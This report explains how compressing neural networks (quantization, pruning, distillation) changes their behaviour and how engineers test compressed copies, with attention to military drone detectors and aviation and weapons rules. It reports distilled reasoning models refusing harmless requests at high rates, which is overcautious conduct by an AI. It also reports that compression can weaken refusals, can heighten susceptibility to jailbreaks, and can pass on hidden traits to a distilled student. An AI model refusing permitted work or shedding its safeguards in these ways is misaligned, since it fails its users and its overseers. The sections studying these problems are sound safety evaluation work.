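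Distillation also trains the student to match only certain teacher outputs on certain inputs, and nothing forces a match elsewhere. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls distillation a lossy projection. If the images used for distillation show only clear weather, the student may respond differently from the teacher in fog.

A student often fails to match its teacher even when it has the capacity to. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave the teacher and student the same design. When trained on plenty of pictures of simple digits, the two models agreed on more than 99 percent of the test pictures. With a larger network and 100 classes of photographs, agreement was far lower, even after the team added artificial pictures to the training data. One main reason was that training didn't find the weights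 that would have matched the teacher, so a bigger student wouldn't solve the problem.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found something similar in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Distillation made the small models more accurate, but on math problems, the students that agreed most with their teachers weren't reliably better. Good students also didn't always reproduce their teacher's reasoning.

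### What students lose

Robustness is one property that may not carry over from a teacher model to its distilled student. Wang cites a study of models that analyze program code, in which deliberate attacks reduced the students' performance by up to 285 percent more than their teachers'. Accuracy tests had missed differences between student and teacher in up to 62 percent of behavior.

Distillation can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) started with students that already refused harmful requests and distilled them on ordinary tasks. The students improved at the tasks but became more willing to comply with harmful requests. Distilling the refusals themselves can also make students easier to trick, as it did in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual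 Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026). But two of the three models in that study became safer than before when trained on only simple refusals, so the choice of examples seems to matter a great deal.

Distilled models can also refuse the wrong requests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilled reasoning models refused 32 percent of harmless requests in an ethics test, compared with 0.5 percent for ordinary chat models. Yet they declined only 8 percent of questions about events after their training data ended, though declining would often have been right. They leaked less private information than the chat models.

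### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student then chose cats more often when asked for its favorite animal.

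Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same starting model, and their mathematical explanation depends on this condition. Suppose both begin with weights w₀, and the teacher acquires the trait by moving to w₀ + d. The change d makes the teacher's outputs differ from the student's, even when the outputs are only numbers. A student that learns to match those outputs therefore tends to move partly in the direction of d and acquires the trait too. In a network with different starting weights, moving in the same direction need not produce the trait.

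*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows that a shared start helps but isn't necessary. The paper repeated the number experiment with many pairs of small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of the students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in the comparison group did, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19 percent did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

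The effect was stronger between different models when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, as in ordinary distillation, and it appeared in 26 of 30 pairs. Part of this transfer wasn't hidden, though, because the probabilities included those for animal names. In a related test, removing these names from the training signal eliminated almost all transfer between models of two sizes.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it largely disappeared when the standing instructions in the test differed from those in training, and disappeared completely when they retrained all the weights instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues, however, did find it after retraining all the weights of a smaller model. Both studies tested harmless preferences in language models, so they don't show whether a detector's faults would spread this way. Still, the condition that teacher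 and student share starting weights matters for pruned models. A student of a different size can't meet it, but a pruned detector that learns from its own original, like Sabaghian and colleagues', is closely related to its teacher.

### How much test evidence could carry over

| Method | Relation to the original's weights | Use of the original's test results |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization after training | Same weights, rounded | Good evidence for clear decisions if the conversion worked |
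| Pruning without retraining | Some weights unchanged, the rest gone | Some evidence for common cases, little for rare ones |
| Pruning with retraining | Some weights gone, the rest moved | A rough guide to overall accuracy |
| Distillation | New weights | A reason to expect a good student, but hardly any evidence about particular answers |

Hooker and colleagues' results support ranking quantization as the method that changes a model least. INT8 quantization changed 119 to 144 classes, while pruning 90 percent of the weights changed 637. However, light pruning can do less damage than careless quantization, and if an INT8 detector finds nothing, the original's test results don't apply to it. Those results are even weaker evidence when methods are combined. A detector that is pruned, distilled and then rounded to INT8 is a rounded copy of the student, so the student's test results are more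 relevant than the original's.

### Training a small model directly

Instead of compressing a large model, a developer could train and test a small one for a single task, and there are good reasons to expect it to be more predictable. It would have no larger original whose results someone might cite by mistake, and no teacher from which to inherit unwanted traits. A detector trained on five classes of vehicle also has a much narrower range of behavior to test than a general model compressed to fit the same board.

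The drawback of training a small model directly is lower accuracy. On VisDrone, a directly trained small YOLOv8 with 11.1 million weights scored 46.5, while Sabaghian and colleagues' compressed detector scored 47.9 with 6.8 million. Ramesh and colleagues' smallest language model did about 10 percent better on math after distillation than after ordinary training on the same task. The gap is larger in Hinton and colleagues' digit-recognition experiment, but their directly trained network lacked the usual measures against overfitting, which exaggerates the benefit of distillation.

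These comparisons show how much accuracy direct training loses, but none measures any gain in predictability. A loss of 1.4 points on VisDrone might be acceptable if the direct model's failures were easier to find in testing. A small detector trained directly still has to be compiled and often rounded to INT8, and in Karimov and colleagues' tests, the smallest detectors lost the most accuracy in that step.

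## How can a compressed copy be checked against its original?

The most convincing check is to repeat the original model's full test with the compiled file, on the chip that will run it. Engineers can avoid some of this testing by showing that the copy stays close to the original, either on a set of recorded inputs or, for very small networks, by mathematical proof. Statistical tests show whether a measured drop in performance is larger than chance would produce, and quick screens help engineers choose which copies to test further.

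| Method | What a pass shows | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Full test | The copy meets its requirements on the test inputs | Labeled inputs and the real chip |
| Error budget | The copy stays within the margin the original left, on the inputs compared | Labeled inputs for the original only |
| Formal verification | The two models differ by less than a bound on every input in a region | A very small network and an exact model of its arithmetic |
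| Paired test | Any loss is probably smaller than a chosen margin | Hundreds to tens of thousands of labeled inputs |
| Screen | A known warning sign is absent | Minutes to hours, and thresholds tuned on similar copies |

### Testing the copy itself

In a full test, engineers treat the copy as a new model and repeat every test that the original passed. They run the compiled file on the drone's own board, with the thresholds it will use in flight. This can catch faults from any step between training and takeoff, even if the engineers don't know which step caused them.

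Running the test on a small detector is quick. Rey and colleagues measured 20.5 milliseconds per frame at INT8, and at that speed 10,000 pictures take less than four minutes. Labeling the pictures and flying the drone are the expensive parts.

Even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty. If the copy fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, engineers usually set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

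(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. A single failure in those trials raises the bound to about 0.16 percent.

The bound is valid only if the trials are independent, and neighboring video frames are not. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 frames cover 100 seconds, which might include only 30 encounters with vehicles. If the compressed copy tends to get a whole encounter right or wrong, the sample is closer to 30 trials, and the bound is about 10 percent.

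### Giving the copy an error budget

In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) propose a way to avoid repeating the whole test. They work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and designed the method with aviation guidance in mind. In their definition, a copy preserves the semantics of the original if it implements the same model description and still meets every limit the original met on the test data, even if its outputs differ slightly.

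Suppose a model estimates a vehicle's position and the error must not exceed 5 meters. With f for the true value, f₁ for the original's output and f₂ for the copy's, the triangle inequality gives

|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|

Suppose the error limit is 5 meters. If the original's worst error is 4.2 meters, the compressed copy meets the limit as long as its output never differs from the original's by more than 0.8 meters. In the worst case, the copy adds 0.8 meters to the original's largest error, for a total of 5 meters.

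Only the original's errors have to be measured against true positions. Engineers can then compare the two models on any recorded footage, labeled or not. The budget is stricter than necessary. For example, a copy that differs from the original by 2 meters where the original was almost exact would exceed the budget but still meet the 5-meter limit. A copy that exceeds its budget may therefore still be fit for use, but it needs a full test.

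The allowed error can be very small. In a system that calculates distance from the width of a bounding box, an error of 0.8 meters at a range of 200 meters corresponds to a 0.4 percent error in the width, or 0.16 pixels for a box 40 pixels wide.

For a classifier, the budget limits how far each score may move. If no score moves by more than ε, the answer can change only where the original's top two scores are within 2ε of each other. If the original labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and 30 of those 900 are that close, the copy will get at least 870 right. Valot and colleagues calculate the lowest possible accuracy for a series of deviations and pick the largest deviation that is still acceptable. For a detector, they move the corners of each box by up to ε in the worst direction and recalculate average precision. This accounts for boxes that shift, but a box that the copy drops has no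 corners to compare, so the scores need a separate limit.

One of their formulas seems to underestimate how much the copy's error can rise. For measures based on squared errors, it puts the maximum rise at ε² + 2ε × |bias|, where bias is the original's average signed error. Suppose the original is off by +1 on one input and −1 on another, so the bias is 0 and the mean squared error is 1. If the copy moves each output 0.1 further from the correct value, the mean squared error rises by 0.21 to 1.21, but the formula gives a maximum rise of 0.01. The true worst case replaces |bias| with the original's average absolute error.

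### Two helicopter models

Valot and colleagues tried the method on two small networks for helicopters. One estimates the aircraft's weight from 20 measurements, and they tested it on 4,288 samples. The other estimates the loads on the aircraft, and they tested it on 2,000 samples. For both, the tightest limit came from R², the share of variation in the true values that the model accounts for. Under that limit, the copy could differ from the original by up to 0.008 in the weight model and 0.015 in the load model.

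On an embedded processor at FP32, both models stayed within a millionth of the original, far inside the limits. Both also passed with FP16 and 16-bit integers. Only the weight model passed with 14-bit integers. Both failed with 12-bit integers, 10-bit integers and BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format that keeps fewer digits than FP16.

Under the stricter worst case for squared errors, the published figures imply a limit of about 0.003 for both models. The FP16 weight model's largest deviation was also about 0.003, so it would be borderline. The team ran all the reduced-precision versions on an Intel server, not on the embedded processor, and didn't test INT8, the format that matters most for drones. Since 12 bits failed, 8 bits would probably fail too under the same limits and rounding method.

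These results cover only the inputs the team tested, and the paper acknowledges that an untested input could produce a larger deviation. It suggests that future work could prove the limit or bound the probability of exceeding it. The rule of three gives a simple bound on that probability. If 3,000 independent inputs from the conditions of use all stay within the budget, then probably fewer than about 0.1 percent of such inputs would exceed it.

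### How exactly the copy has to match

A budget is easier to meet if engineers control more of the details that can differ between the two models. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of replication, each including the ones before it.

| Level | What the description fixes | Example of what it settles |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematics, with ideal real numbers | Which layers exist and what each one calculates |
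| SL1 | The number formats | What happens when an 8-bit integer at its maximum of 127 increases by 1 |
| SL2 | The order of every single operation | Whether the program calculates (a + b) + c or a + (b + c) |
| SL3 | The use of the hardware | When the chip rounds an intermediate result |

At SL3 the copy's outputs are bit-for-bit identical to the original's, so the original may use the full 5 meters allowed in the example. Reaching SL3 takes a lot of work because engineers would have to reproduce the internals of one particular version of the training software. Lower levels take less work but allow larger differences between the copy and the original, so the original has to perform better to compensate.

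Many toolchains don't clearly specify even the lowest level. Valot and colleagues report that ONNX, the exchange format Rey and colleagues used, leaves out critical details of some operations. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) gives max pooling as an example of how this can cause problems. Max pooling shrinks a picture by keeping the largest value in each small window, and if the windows don't fit exactly, the software pads the edges. The Keras training software pads only the right and bottom edges, while PyTorch pads all four.

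A conversion program that ignores where a network adds padding changes what the network calculates, even before any weights are rounded. For example, a layer might divide the row 1, 5, 2 into windows two values wide and keep the largest value in each. With padding on the right, the windows hold (1, 5) and (2), so the result is 5 and 2. With padding on both sides, they hold (1) and (5, 2), so the result is 1 and 5. Gauffriau and colleagues recommend NNEF, a format whose text states the padding at every edge.

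### Proving a limit for every input

Formal verification covers inputs that nobody has tried. The engineer chooses a region, such as all inputs within a small distance of a given one, and the software tries to prove that a property holds everywhere in it. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, discuss two properties that suit compressed copies. Within the region, two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs never differ by more than ε, and top-1 equivalent if they always predict the same class.

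The proof works with ranges instead of single values. In the simplest method, the software calculates a lower and upper limit for each neuron's value, layer by layer. These ranges quickly become too wide. If x lies between −1 and 1, the method puts x − x between −2 and 2, because it doesn't track that both values are the same x. Zonotopes avoid this by representing every value as a center plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, so that x − x cancels to 0. Each rounding adds a new unknown that can shift the value by up to half a rounding step.

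Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, use this method to compute a proven limit on the difference between a network and its quantized copy. They tested ten networks from ACAS Xu, a standard set for aircraft collision avoidance, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. They compared their best version, which adds constraints to the zonotopes, with the fast stage of *QEBVerif* (2022), an earlier tool for the same purpose. The table gives the average width of the proven range for the difference, so smaller is better.

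| Distance from the central input | Constrained zonotopes | Fast stage of the earlier tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 0.074 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 0.102 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Each proof took less than a second on average. But widening the region less than ninefold made the new method's range about 500 times as wide. At a distance of 0.074, its ranges were almost the same for 6, 8 and 10 bits, so most of their width comes from approximations in the proof, not rounding. When the fast stage of *QEBVerif* can't prove a limit, the tool can turn the question into an exact optimization problem, which takes much longer to solve.

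These networks are tiny, with five inputs, 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights each. The small aerial detector *AeroEdge* has 200 times as many weights, and a 640 by 640 pixel color image contains 1.2 million input values. These methods are therefore far from able to produce a proof for a whole drone detector, though they might work for a small network that turns a few sensor readings into a steering command.

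Faster computers alone won't close that gap. Every hidden neuron in these networks is either on or off for a given input, so 300 neurons allow up to 2^300 patterns, a number with 91 digits. Once the pattern is known, the rest is easy, but no known method avoids searching an enormous number of patterns in the worst case. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the standard verification problem remains NP-complete when networks are quantized to a fixed number of bits, as it is for exact numbers. Teuber and colleagues show that proving either kind of equivalence is about equally hard.

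The verification tool VeryDiff gains speed by calculating limits on the difference between two networks at every layer. This works well when their weights are similar, as they are for a pruned network and its original. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast as a leading general verifier. It didn't make it easier to prove top-1 equivalence, which requires both networks to rank the same class first, so its developers proposed a weaker property that requires agreement only where the network is confident. VeryDiff could prove this property over larger regions and in over four times as many cases as the general verifier. However, the property excludes inputs where the network is less confident, which is where compression changes the most answers, and it depends on confidence scores that compression can distort.

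A proof also has to describe the chip's arithmetic. In floating point, the order of additions can change the result. At FP32, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 instead of 1 if the chip adds the 1 first, because the format can't hold the intermediate sum exactly. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can be correct about the ideal network and still be wrong about the deployed one. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a promising way around this, because its rounding errors have known limits. An INT8 copy may therefore be easier to verify than its floating-point original in this respect, provided the proof includes how the chip rescales its sums.

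### Counting flips in pairs

When a network is too large for a proof, engineers have to test it on samples. The efficient way is to run both models on the same inputs and look only at the flips, which are inputs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Let b be the number that only the original gets right and c the number that only the copy gets right. If compression does no net harm, each flip is equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce at least b flips against the copy out of b + c.

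Suppose the original gets 900 of 1,000 pictures right and the copy gets 891. The copy misses 12 that the original got right and gets 3 right that the original missed. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of 12 or more losses among these 15 changes would be 1.8 percent, which is good evidence that the copy is worse. If engineers compared 90.0 with 89.1 percent as if the results came from separate sets of pictures, the difference would be only about two-thirds of its standard error, and they would dismiss it as noise.

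Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied this test to language models at Amazon, using up to 25,282 questions. They first reran the same model, either with no changes or after changing only the software, the number of graphics processors or the type of processor. Between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of the scored answers flipped, but the test correctly found no loss. When they rounded the key-value cache and attention calculations of a model with 70 billion weights to 8 bits, the test detected a loss of 0.3 points.

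The number of flips alone was a poor guide to damage. In a smaller model, one 8-bit format flipped 8.7 percent of the answers with no measurable loss, while another flipped 9.0 percent and lost 0.8 points. Kübler and colleagues therefore criticize Dutta and colleagues for treating flips as a sign of degradation. This criticism is fair if the goal is to learn whether the copy is worse on average. But someone who relies on the original's results for particular targets also needs to know how many answers changed, so it makes sense to report both b and c.

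Paired testing can also expose software faults. A 4-bit copy of the 70-billion-weight model scored 17.7 percent where the original scored 57.2. The score fell much less when the same file ran in another program, so the team suspects a bug in the first program.

A test on all inputs together can miss a loss in a rare class, just as overall accuracy can. In the earlier example of 100 radars among 10,000 pictures, the net loss of 30 radars could come from 33 losses and 3 gains, while the other pictures might show 500 losses and 500 gains. Dividing b − c by √(b + c) gives 5.0 for the radars, which is very strong evidence of damage, but only 0.9 for the whole set. Kübler and colleagues use this statistic to find the worst-affected of several tasks, and they use a simulation to correct for having picked out the worst one. Engineers could do the same with classes of vehicle.

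### How many inputs, and how small a difference?

The number of inputs needed depends on the loss to be detected, δ, and on the share of inputs that flip. More flips in both directions make a given loss harder to see. The formula for the power of the test that Kübler and colleagues give leads to

n ≈ 6.2 × (share of flips) / δ²

for an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss at the 5 percent significance level.

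| Loss in accuracy | Inputs needed if 4% flip | If 10% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 620 | 1,500 |
| 1 point | 2,500 | 6,200 |
| 0.3 points | 27,500 | 69,000 |

To show that a compressed model is equivalent to its original, engineers choose in advance the largest difference they would accept and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Kaya used a margin of 5 points in either direction and a 90 percent interval. Finding no significant loss doesn't show equivalence, because a test that is too small will usually miss a real loss.

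Suppose that in a test of 500 inputs, the copy gets 30 wrong that the original got right, and 20 right that the original got wrong. Its score is 2 points lower, and the interval runs from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 0.3, so the copy passes if the margin allows a loss of up to 5 points. If the test had 100 inputs and these counts were 6 and 4, the estimated loss would still be 2 points, but the interval would run from a loss of 7.2 points to a gain of 3.2, and the result would be inconclusive. A 5-point margin may be acceptable for a chat model, but for a weapon's detector it would allow 50 additional misses per 1,000 targets.

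Kaya's refusal tests produced both a finding of equivalence and an inconclusive result. In one test, the judge model's labels showed no change in the refusal rate of the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, with an interval of 3 points either way, so the copy counted as equivalent. The smaller set of human labels gave an estimated change of +0.7 points, but the interval, from −9.1 to +10.7, was too wide to establish whether the copy was equivalent.

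A small sample can also hide a real effect. To check the method, Kaya built a 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B with the same rounding errors as its 4-bit copy, so the two should behave alike. On 150 prompts, the rate of harmful replies rose by 0.7 percentage points in one and 4.7 in the other. On all 562 prompts, the increases were 4.8 and 6.2 points, which removed most of the mismatch.

Engineers also need a null comparison, which shows how much the results change when nothing important has changed. Kaya used an 8-bit copy as the null. Its overall rates were close to the original's, and a 4-bit copy had to shift them by more than the 8-bit copy did to count as different. This works only where 8-bit rounding is harmless. Many detectors lose several points at INT8, and for those a file compiled at FP32 or FP16 would be a better null.

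The whole study took about 108 hours of computing on one laptop-class chip for 207 steps of building, running and judging models. Each step averaged about half an hour, so even a small team can run such tests.

### Cheap screens

A screening test shows which compressed copies need urgent testing and which can wait. The simplest screening tests, such as running the copy on a few pictures with known targets, catch only serious faults.

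Kadadekar developed a screen for language models, the Refusal Template Stability Index. It uses the changes in wording that tend to accompany lost refusals. For each copy, the program measures how far four features have moved from the baseline: the share of replies with the most common opening, the share of openings that occur only once, the variety of openings overall, and the average length of a refusal. It scales each change to a value φ between 0 and 1 and adds them up:

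index = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

The weights w are larger for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals in the study. A copy that scores below 0.10 counts as low risk.

The index flagged all ten copies whose refusals had dropped sharply while their quality held up, and it placed 23 of the 45 copies in the low-risk group. But Kadadekar tuned the index on the same 45 copies. The result held when the program recalculated the weights leaving out one copy at a time, but the choice of features and the cutoff still came from the full set. With only ten dangerous copies, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of 72 percent.

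A much simpler rule, flagging every copy in the AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S or Q2_K format, would have done about as well on these copies. It would have caught all ten dangerous ones and left 22 in the low-risk group, without running any prompts. This rule also comes from looking at the results, so it may fail elsewhere, but its success here makes the study weak evidence for the index. The index also saves less work than it seems to, because engineers still have to send the copy harmful requests and collect its replies, and mainly avoid having to judge those replies. Kadadekar recommends the index only for deciding which copies to test first, says that it is not a certificate of safety, and advises recalibrating it for other software.

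### When the model changes every week

The main objection to these checks is that they take too long. If ground stations retrain a detector on fresh footage and send it to the drones within hours, as Scaleout's platform allows, nobody can repeat the flight tests each time. Waiting is also risky, because the old model may become useless if an enemy changes camouflage.

The objection has force for flight tests and new labels but not for tests on stored pictures, which take minutes. It therefore makes sense to match the amount of testing to the size of the change:

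| Check | When | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Quick comparison | Every build | Run several thousand stored frames on the drone's type of board and compare boxes, labels and scores with those of the new original |
| Paired test | Every build before it goes to the whole fleet, and any build that exceeds a limit in the quick comparison | Count losses and gains on labeled pictures, separately for each class and for haze, noise and distance |
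| Full test with flights | After a change of chip, toolchain, number format, network design or task, and at fixed intervals | Repeat every test of the system |

Engineers could shorten the paired test by dropping inputs that hardly ever flip. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times with some randomness on 12,032 exam questions and found 5,604 whose score never changed. Removing those questions cut the test set by almost half but kept 86 to 89 percent of the flips that two kinds of quantization caused. For a detector, engineers could similarly favor pictures that were close calls. The shortened test should still include plenty of easy pictures, because a wrong quantization range or a faulty conversion can ruin answers that were never close.

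Retraining replaces the original as well as the copy, so a new copy can match its original perfectly even though both have become worse at finding radars. The paired test therefore has to compare the new copy with the last copy that passed a full test. If it compared each build only with the previous one and allowed a loss of up to 1 point each time, ten updates could lose 10 points without failing a check.

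Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At the 5 percent significance level, about two or three of 52 harmless weekly updates would fail. A stricter level reduces these alarms but makes real losses easier to miss, unless the test set grows.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of such a scheme on drones, so its error rates are unknown. Between full tests, the stored frames can't show how a new steering model reacts to its own mistakes in flight. They also don't include newly seen vehicles or camouflage, which may be the reason for the update. A few thousand frames provide little evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 encounters. If the set has only 20 pictures of a class of target, a model that gets them all right could still plausibly fail on up to 14 percent of that class.

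## What do test rules require when a model is compressed?

Under European guidance for civil aviation, developers should identify every change they make to a model after training, including compression, and test the compressed copy again. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires tests of whole weapon systems and of later changes. This probably covers a compressed copy, though the directive doesn't mention compression, and officials can decide how much testing a change needs. The Pentagon office that directs much of this retesting lost most of its staff in 2025.

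### Civil aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper lists objectives that EASA expects to set for anyone seeking approval of a machine learning system. It isn't binding and doesn't apply to military aircraft, but it is unusually specific about the steps between training a model and using it in flight.

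EASA calls the original the trained model and the fielded copy the inference model. Developers turn the first into the second in three steps. Conversion removes the parts used only for training and puts the model into a format the aircraft's computer can read. Optimization adapts it to that computer's resources, for example by changing the number format. In the last step, they build the software or hardware that runs the model.

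Before starting, developers have to write down how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's (objective IMP-01, where IMP stands for implementation). They then have to identify each conversion and optimization, check its effect on behavior and performance, and record the tools and hardware used (IMP-04). An optimization may stay within the implementation phase only if it keeps the model's behavior within the tolerances they set. The paper's examples include switching to fixed-point arithmetic, which is close to what INT8 does. An optimization that changes behavior beyond those tolerances goes back to the learning process, where the developers have to verify its effects.

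For example, Rey and colleagues' drone detector lost 12 points on its detection score at INT8 but nothing at FP16. With a tolerance of one point, the FP16 version would pass and the INT8 version would fail. But EASA doesn't set a tolerance, so a developer could choose 15 points if the system's safety assessment still held. The error-budget method from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA is one way to derive a tolerance from what the system has to achieve.

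The next objectives concern tests of the finished inference model:

| Objective | What the developers do | A fault it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| IMP-06 | Show that the changes haven't harmed the properties the model has to keep | Confidence scores that no longer match precision |
| IMP-07 | Assess the differences between the training computer and the one used for verification | An INT8 file that gives different labels on two chips |
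| IMP-08 | Measure performance on the test data | A detector that finds nothing at INT8 |
| IMP-09 | Check that small variations in the input, such as sensor noise, don't upset the outputs | An INT8 detector that loses more than the original under mild noise |
| IMP-10 | Test adverse conditions, such as snow and fog, and unfamiliar inputs | A pruned network that fails on damaged pictures |
| IMP-11 | Test the model on its target computer, then with its sensors and neighboring systems | A shifted score that falls below the drone's threshold |

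The paper calls for performance, stability and robustness tests first on the trained model and again on the inference model, so developers have to test the inference model even if the trained model did well. IMP-07 no longer applies if they verify all the model's properties with the inference model on the target computer, which gives them a reason to test on the real hardware.

Objective IMP-06 covers only the properties that the developers have listed. A team that lists average precision but not confidence calibration could meet it with a detector whose confidence scores have shifted. EASA also expects the objective to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods, but those work only on networks far smaller than a drone's detector. For a detector, the practical choice is to run the same test data through both models and compare the results, a method the paper also mentions.

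According to EASA, its existing hardware guidance doesn't account for the peculiarities of graphics processors, such as operations whose timing varies unpredictably, and these processors will need separate guidance. The Jetson boards on many drones rely on a graphics processor, so a civil developer who uses these boards has no settled way to meet the objective on hardware development (IMP-05).

### What a later change reopens

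EASA sets out which objectives apply again for each kind of change to an approved system. The learning objectives cover how developers trained and tested the original system.

| Change | 15 learning objectives | First 11 implementation objectives |
|---|---|---|
| New chip or new software to run the model | None; earlier evidence stands | All |
| New place of operation, such as another airport | 12 | 10 |
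| New version of the training software | All | All |
| New task | All | All |

When developers move a model to another chip, they can keep the training evidence but must verify the compiled model again. Shin's experiments support this rule. The same trained INT8 classifier labeled about 4 percent of pictures differently on two processors.

A company that buys a trained network and compiles it must meet every implementation objective. If the supplier delivers a compiled model that it has already verified on a target computer, the buyer can skip the first five objectives but must still meet IMP-06 to IMP-11, and it can't use the supplier's test report in place of its own tests.

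### European rules and standards in preparation

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into formal rules. In notice 2025-07, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, for public comment, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The notice's first purpose is to support AI in the areas of aviation that the Act identifies.

EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until August 12, 2026. Issue 02 covers AI that assists a person or works alongside one. Issue 03 adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or absent, and reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and error that developers often use for control models. Both additions bring the guidance closer to how autonomous drones work.

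SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that is meant to supply more detail. They described the draft to American regulators in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. They planned a second ballot in March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but said the schedule might change. The draft covers uncrewed aircraft. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, so the deployed file has to pass, rather than the trained network.

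The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and only models that stop learning before deployment. It won't cover reinforcement learning until the second issue. The first issue also goes no higher than assurance level C, the third-highest of aviation's five levels. Functions whose failure could kill people generally need a higher level, so a developer couldn't use the standard for them.

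### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It applies to weapons that select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. The directive does not mention compression, quantization or number formats, but three of its provisions could apply to a compressed model.

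The broadest rule applies however the military buys a weapon. The hardware and software must pass verification and realistic testing, and any AI must prove robust according to its design requirements. Operational tests use the weapon much as soldiers would, so they normally include the compressed model.

A second provision covers changes made after initial operational testing, the main test in realistic conditions. Any such change must undergo "appropriate" tests to ensure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. Switching a detector from FP16 to INT8 at this stage is clearly a change, but it is less clear how much testing must follow, because the directive ties the extra tests to operating states. A new or revised state calls for tailored tests, and a change to the matrix that describes how the system can move between states may call for a new operational test of the whole system.

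Suppose a drone has three operating states: search, pursuit and attack. Compressing its detector can shift the confidence scores that trigger a pursuit, which can change how often the drone goes from search to pursuit. But compression adds no new states or transitions between them, so an official could reasonably decide that the states and the matrix are unchanged and order only light testing.

The directive also doesn't define "critical safety features", so the phrase can be read narrowly. A compressed detector could miss more radars or confuse more trucks with tanks while the abort command and the limits on the flight area still worked perfectly. An official who counted only the command and the limits as safety features could approve the change. The directive's broader aim of avoiding unintended engagements supports a wider reading that includes the choice of target.

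The third provision, senior review, requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles under an operator's supervision. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, so that the approval no longer covers it.

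Quantizing a detector doesn't change its layers or its task, so most officials would probably consider its algorithm unchanged. They would have a stronger reason to review a distilled model, which is a new network with its own weights. The directive includes no measure of how much a model has changed, such as the share of its answers that differ. In an urgent case, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate requirements to test the weapon and review its legality.

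The directive also requires developers to show that they can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data, which is sensible when an enemy keeps changing its camouflage. But each update to a drone's detector produces a new original model and a new compressed copy, so fast updates are of limited use unless testers can keep up.

### Is the directive still in force?

The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days (by September 3) and annual reviews after that. No replacement seems to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

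There is little sign that the new version will deal with compression. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarizes its purpose as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The presidential memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Those are properties of the deployed system, so they would be a good reason to test the compressed copy, but they don't provide a method for doing so.

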